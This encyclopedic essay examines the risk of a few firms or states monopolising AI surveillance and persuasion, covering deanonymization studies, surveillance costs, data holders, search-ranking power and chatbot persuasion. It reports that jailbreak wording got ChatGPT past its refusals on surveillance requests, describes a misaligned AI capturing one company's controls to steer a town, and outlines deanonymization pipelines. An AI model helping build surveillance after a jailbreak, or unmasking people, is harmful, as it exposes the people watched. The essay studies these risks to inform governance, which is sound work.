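# Monopolisation of AI sensing and influence capabilities as a safety and power risk

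## What sensing and influence capabilities are

Firms and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch people and the physical world, and to change what people do and how machines run. These abilities are monopolised when so few organisations hold them that the people affected cannot replace those organisations, or do without them, in time to matter. Some AI safety and governance researchers consider this dangerous, while others think the abilities are safer with a few careful organisations than with many careless ones.

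In a town of 50,000 people, one company might run the street cameras, supply the AI assistant on most residents' phones and operate the traffic lights. The cameras would show the company where people are. Because the assistant drafts letters and books appointments, the company's records would also cover what residents worry about and whom they plan to meet. The company could change what the assistant recommends or stop traffic at a junction by keeping the lights red. It could have gained this position without anyone planning it, for example by making the cheapest offer for each contract.

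The case against such an arrangement rests on three arguments:

- **Abuse:** whoever directs the company's systems could use them to steer residents, and to hobble the councillors, reporters and judges who would otherwise put a stop to it.
- **Failure:** one bad update, outage or break-in could reach the cameras, the assistants and the junctions on the same afternoon.
- **Takeover by a misaligned system:** an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend would need to capture only one company's controls in order to watch and steer the whole town.

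Parts of this imaginary town already exist. Google's Project Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to model a city's traffic and recommend new signal timings. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports 114 intersections in Boston and 18 cities on four continents. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports more than 100 intersections across 20 neighbourhoods. Vancouver began a pilot on 17 July 2026 that will run to the end of 2027 at no cost to the city, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*. City engineers make the recommended changes, in as little as five minutes. Boston differs from the imaginary town in large part because its engineers can decline Google's recommendations.

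### Sensing, influence, providers and holders

A *sensing capability* is the ability to collect data about people or the physical world and turn it into usable knowledge. Footage that nobody watches gives its owner very little. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of maintaining surveillance at scale. That fall is mostly in the work of turning data into knowledge, which used to require staff to watch the footage. Cameras are only one source of data. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists search queries, emails, the hardware addresses that identify phones to networks, face recognition, and software that reads emotion or detects lies. Dafoe thought it plausible that such data would soon reveal a person's behaviour, intentions and acquaintances. The definition also covers data that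 isn't about people, such as river levels or the load on a power line.

An *influence capability* is the ability to change what people believe or do, or how machines and infrastructure behave. It ranges from persuading people through argument to controlling equipment directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) now provides direct evidence of AI's ability to persuade. Its discussion says that if both sides of a contest can obtain the best systems, leverage could shift to whoever builds and controls those systems, but it also describes ways persuasive AI could distribute power more widely.

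A *provider* is a firm that supplies AI models, or the cloud, network, device or platform through which those models observe and act. A *holder* is whoever can direct a capability, meaning anyone whose instructions the system will carry out, whether a firm, a state or a few people inside one. The two are often different. In Boston, for example, Google provides the traffic model, but the city controls the lights. A government that can compel a camera company to hand over its footage holds a sensing capability even if it owns no cameras. If three administrators at that company can secretly search the footage, they are holders too, regardless of the contract's terms.

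### The control loop

Sensing and influence are best covered together because each makes the other more useful. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) explains why, starting from a definition of control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, outcomes that would happen anyway do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Achieving a goal requires a system that repeats three steps: sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each round of sensing also picks up the effect of the last intervention.

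A thermostat is the simplest case. Someone wants an office to stay within two degrees of 20°C. The sensor reads 17, a rule compares that with the permitted range, and the heating comes on. Some minutes later the sensor reads 19. The system needs both the sensor, to detect when the room is too cold, and the heater, to warm it. Even with both, it will fail if the heater is too weak for a blizzard or the sensor takes only one reading a year. Chin and colleagues use the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term *requisite variety* for the capacity to cope with whatever conditions arise. The person who set the dial is in control, because they chose the goal that the thermostat follows.

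A government runs the same loop with people as its parts. To keep bread affordable, for example, statisticians collect prices, ministers decide on a subsidy, officials pay it out, and the next month's prices show whether it worked. But unlike heaters, officials and bakers have their own goals, so a government works largely through constraints and incentives. Chin and colleagues compare this with a delivery company that sets its drivers' routes and offers bonuses for meeting targets, but doesn't steer the vehicles itself. Giving drivers more discretion helps them cope with problems such as a closed road, but also gives them more room to pursue other goals.

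Citizens also sense and influence what their government does. They watch it and can vote it out, which limits what it can do while staying in office. The government can limit citizens in turn, for example by restricting speech. AI that serves only those in power shifts this balance in their favour, and Chin and colleagues note that a government's control can then grow at the people's expense.

Sensing feeds influence at the decision-making step. Chin and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem that a good regulator must have a good model of what it regulates. An actor that can both intervene and observe the response can keep improving its model, while an actor that can do only one of these has to rely on someone else for the other. In Boston, Google has the driving data and the model, and the city controls the traffic lights. The city could end the arrangement by ignoring Google's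 recommendations, but it would then need another source of driving data to do the same job.

Researchers disagree about whether whole societies can be steered like this. Watson and Brezovec (2025) compare political systems to turbulent ecologies and argue that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that Watson and Brezovec's alternative, which is to observe how a system operates and shape its conditions, is very close to what they themselves mean by control. This reply seems right, but it shows only that a loop can exist. It leaves open how well one works on millions of people who may notice it and change their behaviour, and the argument from abuse depends heavily on this.

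Chin and colleagues later discuss how concentration affects humanity as a whole. They argue that civilisation has been resilient because it relies on many institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. By late 2025 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied an estimated 88% of the market in which businesses connect their own software to large language models. Because these companies' models share training data and design, the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers could give way to mistakes that a few systems make in common. On this view control is not zero-sum, since everyone can lose some of it at once. But there is little evidence that different providers' models fail together. Market share shows only how many businesses are exposed to each provider. The paper's example is a series of failures at Amazon's online shop in March 2026, after the company had required most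 of its engineers to use its coding agent, Kiro. Those failures involved one company's own software, and Amazon disputed that its AI tools were to blame.

### Market share, privacy loss and AI takeover

The 88% figure measures business use of language models, which doesn't show who can observe a given town. A local contractor with no share of that market may run every camera on the town's streets, while a firm with a large share sees none of the footage. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, uses "monopolization" in the ordinary sense of market dominance. AI Now Institute (2025) warns elsewhere that market power is not the only concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that pooled the judgements of 272 experts, includes unequal wealth in its definition of "power centralization". A remark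 printed in the study describes as "fairly conclusive" the fact that ten companies, most of them in AI, make up 38% of the S&P 500 share index, but that figure reflects share prices rather than the ability to observe or influence people. In a more relevant example from the study, three corporations build up a critical mass of data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

Loss of privacy and monopolisation of sensing and influence overlap, but either can occur without the other. If a medical database leaks online, the patients lose their privacy but nobody gains a monopoly. Conversely, Dafoe mentions that cryptography would let an authority search people's data for signs of crime without reading it. That would protect a good deal of privacy, but the authority would still decide what to search for. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that both the accumulation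 of information and its use, including for manipulation, make surveillance a problem. Influence may not even need private information. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI's advantage appeared to come from the volume of information it gave in each conversation. If that holds up, sensing contributes less to persuasion than the idea of a single loop between sensing and influence suggests.

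The argument from abuse does not depend on an AI takeover, in which an AI system acts for itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people while behaving exactly as its operators intend, and Dafoe lists "robust totalitarianism" and misaligned AI as separate sources of catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic effects. They class power concentration "as AI capabilities become monopolized" as systemic, but acknowledge that real cases mix the categories. Takeover is relevant here only because a monopoly might make it easier.

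### A short history of the worry

The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". On 28 December 1948, *Le Monde* published a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. According to *La machine à gouverner* (Triclot, 2010), the review appeared a few weeks after the book, under a headline that translates as "towards the governing machine". Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather data on production, markets and opinion, and use average human psychology to work out what would probably happen next. The state that owned it would be the best-informed player in every game and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and "planned co-operation". Dubarle also had doubts, because the volume of information was enormous and people change the rules as they play. He thought the predictions would be stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance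 of the masses, or if people had enough good will to leave the decisions to a privileged few.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society* (1950, revised 1954). He thought the machine far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He gave what is still about the clearest statement of the argument from abuse, writing that the real danger was that a person or group might use such machines to increase their control over everyone else.

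Much of the later literature on surveillance concerned companies. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) summarises the best-known account, which Shoshana Zuboff published in 2019 under the name "surveillance capitalism". In her account, firms such as Google and Facebook earn money from accurate predictions of what users will do, and they gather ever more data to make those predictions accurate. With enough data, they can shape behaviour as well as predict it.

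In 2018, Dafoe described a political form of this risk, "robust totalitarianism", in which ubiquitous sensors, lie detection, social manipulation and autonomous weapons together shift power from publics towards elites and especially leaders. He did not think this shift was inevitable. Personal AI advisers might strengthen citizens, and extensive surveillance might also help states check that others are keeping an agreement on AI.

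*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) links surveillance, persuasion and lasting control in a single argument. Few actors have the data centres, computing power and data that advanced AI needs. Those few can monitor a whole population without enlisting millions of willing functionaries, and can use persuasive systems and censorship to decide which accounts of events people trust. They can also use autonomous weapons to exert force. Dictatorships have often fallen when the dictator died, but an AI system does not die, so this control could last, perhaps permanently, which the paper calls "lock-in".

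Dafoe had already set out most of these ideas and used the phrase "totalitarian backsliding". Hendrycks and colleagues added a reason why such a regime might endure. They also warned that a government that fears terrorists with AI may restrict the technology to a trusted minority, and so create the kind of regime they describe. Their paper is an overview for a wide audience and makes its case partly through invented stories. Its claim of permanence is the weakest part of the argument, because it is based on only one of the several ways in which regimes have ended.

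More recent work increasingly describes existing systems rather than forecasting future ones. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) groups city-wide face recognition, predictive policing dashboards and systems that delete social media posts in real time as one family of tools that automate decisions with no human in the loop. A deletion system of that kind carries out the whole control loop, from detecting a post to removing it, in one product. *From Democracies to Autocracies* points out that these tools are also used outside autocracies, and that police departments in the United States have used predictive systems from private companies.

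None of this proves that concentration leads to disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reasonably requires anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction would fail.

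## What AI providers and states can observe

Sensing takes three steps. The first is *collection*, in which a device or service records something, such as a car passing a camera or a question typed into a phone. The second is *access* to the record, and the third is *interpretation*, or working out what the record shows. A police force that wants to know who went to a meeting needs a camera near the door, a way to open the footage and a way to put names to the faces, and it learns very little if any one of these is missing.

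AI mainly affects the interpretation of surveillance data, which used to be the limiting step. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) revisits the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency, which Ball covered for the *Guardian*. The agency's director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyse that much material in real time. When it had to justify the programme to Congress, the only result it could show was that it had caught one donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab.

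Ball concludes that pervasive surveillance now depends on policy and budgets alone. The budget is easy to estimate.

### The cost of reading everything

Suppose a million people each produce 10,000 words a day in messages, emails, calls and conversation, and a provider or state already has all 10 billion words as text. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, the output of 12 people. Reading everything would take about 83,000 analysts and, at $20 an hour, cost about $13 million a day in wages.

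Providers charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so 10 billion words is about 13 billion tokens. Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, its most capable reasoning model, at $4 per million input tokens, or half that for batch jobs. One day's reading therefore costs $52,000, or $26,000 in batches. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model for routine work, costs $0.10 per million, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). At that price, a day's reading costs $1,300, and a year's costs about 47 cents for each person watched.

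Output costs extra. A 100-token note on every person would add $50 a day with Luna and $2,000 with Carbon, and more if the model generates long reasoning before each note. Reading the notes is a bigger difficulty, because a million of them contain about 75 million words, enough to occupy 625 analysts. In practice, the holder would have to use the model to select which people warrant a human's attention.

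The example also leaves out how hard it would be for the holder to collect and access the data. Most of those 10,000 words are speech that no device stores, and the rest is spread across many companies. Prices also don't show how well a cheap model understands sarcasm or private jokes. But the cost of reading a whole city's messages is no longer prohibitive, as it was when people had to read them.

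### Who holds the data

Different organisations hold the main kinds of data, and others can often get hold of it.

| Source | Who holds the data | Who else can get access |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Governments with their own satellites; commercial operators such as Planet | Customers who buy images, within the limits of the operator's licence |
| Street cameras | Cities, police forces, shops, and firms such as Flock that supply the cameras and software | Other police forces on a shared network |
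| Doorbell cameras | The household; the maker, such as Amazon (Ring) or Google (Nest), for recordings in its cloud | Police, with the owner's consent or a legal order |
| Phones | Apple or Google for the services they run; the mobile network, for rough location; app makers | Advertisers and data brokers, through apps; states, through legal orders |
| Cars | The manufacturer, through the car's own mobile connection | Insurers, data brokers and police, depending on contracts and local law |
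| Smart glasses | The wearer; the maker, such as Meta, for anything the wearer sends to its AI assistant | People the wearer shares with; states, through legal orders |
| Bought location data | Data brokers | Paying customers, including government agencies |
| Conversations with AI assistants | The provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic; often the employer, for a work account | States, through legal orders; other services that the user connects |

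Whether a device's maker gets its data depends largely on where the data is processed. *Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) sorts sensors on this basis. A traditional sensor has no internet connection, so someone has to collect its data deliberately. An "IoT" (internet of things) sensor sends its readings over the internet, nearly always to a central store. An "AIoT" sensor streams everything to a server where AI interprets it, so the company running the server holds the full stream for at least a while. An "Edge AI" sensor does some or all of this work on the device or a nearby phone. A "TinyML" sensor does it all on its own chip and may send out only the result, such as whether a person is standing in front of it.

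A doorbell of the last kind could announce a visitor without giving its maker any video. But makers have a commercial reason to prefer central storage. Stewart and colleagues describe a shift towards selling sensors cheaply and charging a recurring fee for cloud storage and analysis. A software update may also change what a connected device sends, so buyers can't always rely on the original design.

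Satellites reveal the least about individuals. Each pixel in the sharpest images on general sale covers about 30 centimetres of ground, which is enough detail to count the cars outside a factory but not to recognise a face. Street cameras can show much more, especially when they share a database. A network of number-plate readers can combine records of when a car passed each junction to reconstruct its route and show where it goes every week. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) reports that local police in the United States use Flock's cameras to track number plates, and that the immigration agency ICE uses software from Palantir, a data-analysis company, to track immigrants.

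People who own no sensors can buy personal data on the market. Ball explains that an anonymous social media account can be tied to a name if its owner once used it to log in to a delivery service or connected it to a shop for a discount, because that link can end up in a dataset that federal agencies can legally buy. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, says that abilities once associated with the NSA or CIA are now on sale to any "contractor in Virginia". Having many sellers works against monopoly because no single firm controls the supply. But a customer with the money to buy from all the brokers and the means to join their datasets can see more than any one broker.

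Conversations with AI assistants are the newest source and may be the most revealing, because people explain what they want and why. Providers' use of these conversations depends on their terms. For developers who build on its models, Google uses content from the free tier to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. Providers can also inspect conversations for misuse. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) recounts that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, which it attributed to China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. OpenAI could describe this activity because it could see what the users typed. Users can keep their conversations from providers by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own computer.

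### Putting names to anonymous writing

Anyone can read forum posts, reviews and published interviews, and often only a pseudonym protects the writer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection that gives. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave a description of each person to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, so about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator would have recognised the same clues, and that mainly the cost has changed.

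Even so, identifying someone this way costs roughly 800 to 3,000 times as much as having Luna read a day of that person's words. A holder with a limited budget would have Luna read everyone's words and pay to identify only the people whose words were of interest.

Lermen and colleagues built a cheaper pipeline for larger numbers of people and tested it by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts in a pool of about 89,000. A model first summarises the biographical details in each account's posts. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, and picks the 100 accounts closest to each profile. One model then chooses the most likely account or none, and a stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score. With the confidence cut-off set so that 99% of its answers were right, the pipeline found 45.1% of the matches. A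 method adapted from the one researchers used in 2008 to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings found 0.1%.

That older method was designed for tables of ratings, so free text is a hard test for it. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with AI agents on ratings data. Each agent was given a few of one Netflix customer's ratings, with errors added to the stars and dates, and had to find that customer's record among 1,000. With only two ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right record 79.2% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time. The older method scored 56.0% or 60.2%, depending on how large an error in the dates it allowed. With eight ratings, all of them scored above 97%. The models' main advantage on this kind of data is that they don't need an expert to design the attack, since they were given only general instructions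 in plain English.

Ko and colleagues also gave agents tasks framed as ordinary analysis, with no request to identify anyone. Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a holder's staff could come across identities without looking for them.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used more recent models. It covered 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about their work. For each person, a model wrote a fictional interview that included real details but left out direct identifiers. The five best of the 15 model set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people, and two of those five used open-weight models. Three open-weight models could identify 15% to 28% even without web search, using only what they had learned in training.

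In this experiment, the models gave the correct answer in 91.2% of cases once a search result contained the right name. But even the best set-up found a page with the right name for only 53.3% of the interviews. The models were better at interpreting the evidence than at finding it, which is consistent with interpretation no longer being the main obstacle.

These success rates probably don't carry over to the general public. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real, anonymised interviews about AI at work published by Anthropic, and could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). Part of the gap may come from the smaller model they used there, and some correct guesses may have been impossible to confirm. But the 822 Reddit users had all publicised themselves, unlike most people. Lermen and colleagues' sample has the same problem, since forum users who link to their own LinkedIn pages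 are unlikely to have been very careful about anonymity.

If anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model that unmasks anonymous writers, no provider can monopolise that ability. But few organisations have a city's chat logs, camera footage or location histories, even though almost anyone can now get a model that would make sense of them. As the means to interpret such records become more widely available, who holds a sensing capability increasingly depends on who has access to the records.

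### Help with building surveillance systems

AI can also help with collection, by supplying expertise to people who want to set up their own monitoring. Hussain put 110 requests to ChatGPT in seven categories:

- planning cameras and other physical equipment
- profiling or locating individuals
- writing surveillance software
- disinformation and censorship
- inferring private traits such as health or political belief
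- designing automated monitoring
- combining several of these.

Of the 110 requests, 55 were in plain language and 55 were jailbreaks, worded to get around the model's refusals by, for example, presenting the task as fiction or academic work. All were sent through the public website without a login between March and May 2026.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests and 40 of the 55 jailbreaks. When Hussain repeated the 22 plain requests that had failed with a standard jailbreak phrase in front, 8 succeeded. Help was most common for requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12) and least common for disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). ChatGPT answered a plain request about reading number plates across a metropolitan area, for example, by explaining how to turn the sightings into timelines and route reconstructions. In a few cases ChatGPT refused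 and then supplied working code for a narrower version of the task.

Hussain developed the 110 requests by trial and error on ChatGPT itself, so these numbers don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps in general. One person judged all the answers, although two AI judges agreed with that person's verdicts between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time. Many of the requests are for things that also have lawful uses, such as a face-recognition system for 500 cameras.

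A more serious gap is that the study doesn't compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search. Hussain accepts that much of the information is already available in manuals and forums, but argues that ChatGPT adds value by gathering it and fitting it to the user's situation. That is plausible, particularly for a small police force or company with few engineers. If so, such assistants make it easier for newcomers to develop sensing capabilities, which makes those capabilities somewhat less concentrated. But assistants can't supply the cameras or the years of stored records that established organisations have.

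### Intelligence agencies

States with large intelligence agencies have long had such records, and far less is known about how they use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 3 November 2026, is mainly about the United Kingdom. It concludes that agencies "appear" to use AI to gather and make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the tools can "likely" analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movement, and pick out intelligence targets.

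Privacy International's account is hedged because it had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. In 2024, for example, the heads of the CIA and MI6 said that their agencies used AI to summarise material and find key information in "a sea of data", with help from private companies. The *Financial Times* reported in 2021 that the British government had contracted with Amazon Web Services to host its intelligence agencies' data. In July 2025 the government gave its National Security Strategic Investment Fund another £330 million over four years, for technologies that may include AI. In early 2025, American officials reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders.

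This is good evidence that agencies are buying and using AI, but we can learn little from it about how many people the tools cover or how often they are wrong. The Amazon contract also doesn't show that Amazon can read what it stores, since a host may hold only encrypted files. Privacy International thinks AI may change surveillance as much as the growth of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s. That is a reasonable guess about scale, but the internet's growth gave agencies far more to collect, while AI lets them understand more of what they already have.

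### How complete the picture can be

Much of the technology for the surveillance dystopia of science fiction exists, and Ball says the dystopia itself is already here. But an AI provider or state using this technology would still make mistakes and have gaps in its data, and some of the people it watched would hide.

Mistakes multiply when a system searches for people who mostly aren't in its records. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of the system's answers that are right:

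$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+\pi F+(1-\pi)P}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of the people searched for who are in the records. Of those people, the system names a share $T$ correctly and a share $F$ wrongly. It also gives a name to a share $P$ of the people who are not in the records. If $T$ is 50%, $F$ is 2% and $P$ is 1%, then 96% of the names it gives are correct when everyone searched for is in the records. When only one person in 100 is, that falls to 33%.

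A holder can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues report that their method could still find 9% of the possible matches at 90% precision when only one person in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that requires $P$ to be about one in a million. They tested 5,000 people who had no match, far too few to establish such a low rate. Even if the method made no wrong guesses among those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as about one in 1,700, which would put precision below 2%.

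The same arithmetic applies to face recognition, where mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. Stewart and colleagues note that the physical properties of camera sensors affect how they render different skin tones, which affects the software that reads the images. Hussain mentions a Black man in the United States whom police arrested after a false match. Inaccuracy doesn't necessarily make a system less dangerous. A careful police force would treat a 33% match as a lead to check, but a government that only wanted to frighten people might arrest all three people.

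Gaps in the data offer more protection, at least to people who leave few traces. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two profiles and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who pays in cash, posts nothing and leaves their phone at home is still hard to follow, though living like that is increasingly inconvenient.

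End-to-end encryption hides the content of a message from the service that carries it, but not from the devices at either end or the other people in the conversation. Ball describes a hypothetical case in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas that spend months earning trust and then join protesters' Signal and Telegram groups, where the FBI could read messages without breaking the encryption. A user who pastes an encrypted chat into an ordinary online assistant for a summary also gives the text to the assistant's provider. Because encryption denies access to messaging companies and networks, it makes the firms that control phones and assistants relatively more important.

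People can also try to disguise themselves. Wen and Li tested several disguises on 143 interviews, chosen from those in which at least one model had already identified the speaker. After standard software masked names and places, at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones worked better. It reduced the models' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, and no model could identify the speaker in 44 of the interviews. Some models flagged the resulting contradictions but attributed them to transcription errors.

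Telling the models to respect privacy lowered the average further, to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found it, so anyone with access to the search records could have read the name.

A whistleblower who hides their identity by changing the workplace, dates and job title can reveal much less. Disguise is even harder for people who organise others, such as protest leaders and union representatives, because they have to be easy to reach and so leave more identifying traces than most people do.

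## Influence over what people believe and choose

Suppose a town is about to vote on rent control and a resident asks the AI assistant on her phone for help. The company behind the assistant could influence her in three ways. It could have the assistant argue for one side or choose which articles she sees first when she searches. If she lets the assistant manage her news subscriptions, the company could also sign her up to a particular newspaper unless she objects.

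Researchers have tested chatbot persuasion on tens of thousands of people, and there is good evidence that search engines steer clicks by how they rank results. There is much less evidence about the defaults that assistants set. One measure can be applied to all three kinds of influence, because it depends only on how much people's behaviour changes.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define performative power as the largest average change that a firm can cause in its users by changing its algorithm. They wanted a measure that didn't depend on prices or market shares, since many platforms charge users nothing and people can easily hold accounts on several at once. In symbols,

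$$P=\sup_{f\in F}A(f),\qquad A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\,\mathrm{dist}\big(z_i,\,z_i^{f}\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of users and $F$ is the set of changes the firm could make. For user $i$, $z_i$ is what the user does now and $z_i^{f}$ is what they would do if the firm made change $f$. dist measures the difference between the two, and $\mathbb E$ averages over chance. $A(f)$ is the average effect of change $f$ across all users, and the supremum, $\sup$, is the largest of these averages.

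For example, ten people let an assistant book their taxis. It uses firm A unless they ask for another, and so far nobody has. The provider changes the default to firm B. Three people accept the change, and seven tell the assistant to go back to A. If dist is 1 for someone who ends up with a different firm and 0 for everyone else, the average is 0.3. The provider's performative power over these bookings is the maximum average it could reach with any change, so it is at least 0.3. Some other change, such as hiding firm A, might have moved more people.

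A test of one change can show that a firm has power, but not that it lacks it. The figure also applies only to the behaviour measured, so the same provider might have a power of 0.3 over taxi bookings and close to zero over votes. Hardt and colleagues stress that power is different from harm. If firm B is cheaper and just as good, the three people who switched are better off.

Nobody can observe the same person under both defaults, so experimenters compare randomly chosen groups. This can understate the power. If three people in ten moved from A to B and another three from B to A, the totals would be the same even though six had changed firms.

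The definition covers changes a firm hasn't yet made as well as past conduct. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, applies it to a service whose traffic forecasts affect which roads drivers take.

### Monopoly, personalisation and competition

Hardt and colleagues study what gives a firm this power using a simple model in which people change themselves to meet an algorithm's criteria. On a video platform, for instance, creators adapt their videos so that the algorithm will promote them. If promotion is worth £500 a month to a creator and her best alternative is worth £400, she will spend up to £100 a month on adapting her videos, or up to £500 if she has no alternative.

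In the model, this puts an upper limit on the firm's power:

$$P\le 2L\,\Delta\gamma,\qquad \Delta\gamma=\max(0,\gamma-\beta)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the value of the service, $\beta$ is the value of the best alternative, and $L$ is the most a person can change, as measured by dist, per pound spent. The factor of 2 allows for people who have already adapted in one direction and must now adapt in the opposite one. A monopoly can have the most power because its users have poor alternatives, which makes $\beta$ small, but it has no power over people who would be just as well off without it.

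A firm can influence people more by setting a separate standard for each person than by setting one for everyone. People who already meet a shared standard needn't change and people far below it give up, whereas personalised standards let the firm push everyone as far as they are willing to go. Hardt and colleagues prove this for a firm that can use any rule, including one tied to each user's identity. A real firm would also have to learn how far each person will go, which is one way that sensing adds to influence.

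Competition between two firms can bring the power of both to zero. In this version of the model, each firm accepts anyone whose score on a single scale passes its threshold, and people always choose the firm that is better for them. Competition drives both thresholds down to the lowest level that avoids a loss. If one firm then raises its threshold, its users go to the other firm and carry on as before, so it has changed nobody's behaviour. This resembles Bertrand competition in economics, in which two sellers of identical goods are enough to remove the power to overcharge.

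The result requires that the two services be perfect substitutes, that users know each firm's terms and can leave freely, and that the firms don't collude. In a related model, Hardt and colleagues show that colluding firms regain the power of a monopoly.

AI assistants don't meet these conditions very well. Users can't leave over a new default or a political slant that they haven't noticed. An assistant that has learned someone's habits over several years is also hard to replace, although this may be getting easier. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, for example, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited people to use a chatbot they had built, and asked those who already used AI to have their old assistant write a handoff document for the new one.

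### The order of search results

Hardt and colleagues took their first estimate from an existing study of search advertising. Showing an advertisement in first place instead of second increased clicks by 0.0048 per view, so the search engine's performative power was at least 0.0048. The measure gives small numbers for anything people rarely do, such as clicking on advertisements. Only 2.3% of views in second place led to a click, so the gain was a 21% increase.

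The numbers are much larger for ordinary search results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) had 85 volunteers install a browser extension that randomly rearranged their Google and Bing results with each search. The experiment ran from September 2023 to January 2024 and produced 45,625 usable clicks. In an initial test round, users gave no sign of noticing the changes.

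Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when a browser extension moved it down one place and about 16% when it moved down two. Google can therefore steer at least 19 percentage points of clicks away from a top result by moving it down one place, and at least 27 by moving it down two. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but only 1.1% of the clicks were on Bing. On searches where Google shows a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and appeared with both the box and advertisements.

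Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. Google's first choice still got more clicks in that position than the results that replaced it, so relevance mattered too. This limits how much a search engine can reorder its results before people notice that they have got worse. The European Commission had to stop a Bing experiment after a week for that reason.

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use their results to estimate the possible effect on a rival comparison site. If 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, Google could redirect about 30% of its traffic.

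The 85 volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted personally, so they don't represent the public. But the Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places, which makes the result more credible.

Clicks reveal less about people's beliefs than about their purchases. Someone who clicks on a different shop probably buys from it, but a reader may disagree with a different article about rent control even after choosing to click on it.

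The closest available evidence on defaults also comes from search results. A results page shows the user lower-ranked options, whereas an assistant that books a taxi may show only a confirmation. Defaults plausibly influence more people than rankings do, at least for small decisions that people don't bother to check. People are likely to look more carefully at an assistant's proposal when choosing a mortgage.

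### Persuasion in conversation

Two large studies published in journals in December 2025 showed that chatbots can change political opinions. Vargiu and Nai (2025) review both in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In the first, by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans discussed the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. The shift was 10 points or more when the subject was a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. People seem much easier to persuade on questions they have thought less about.

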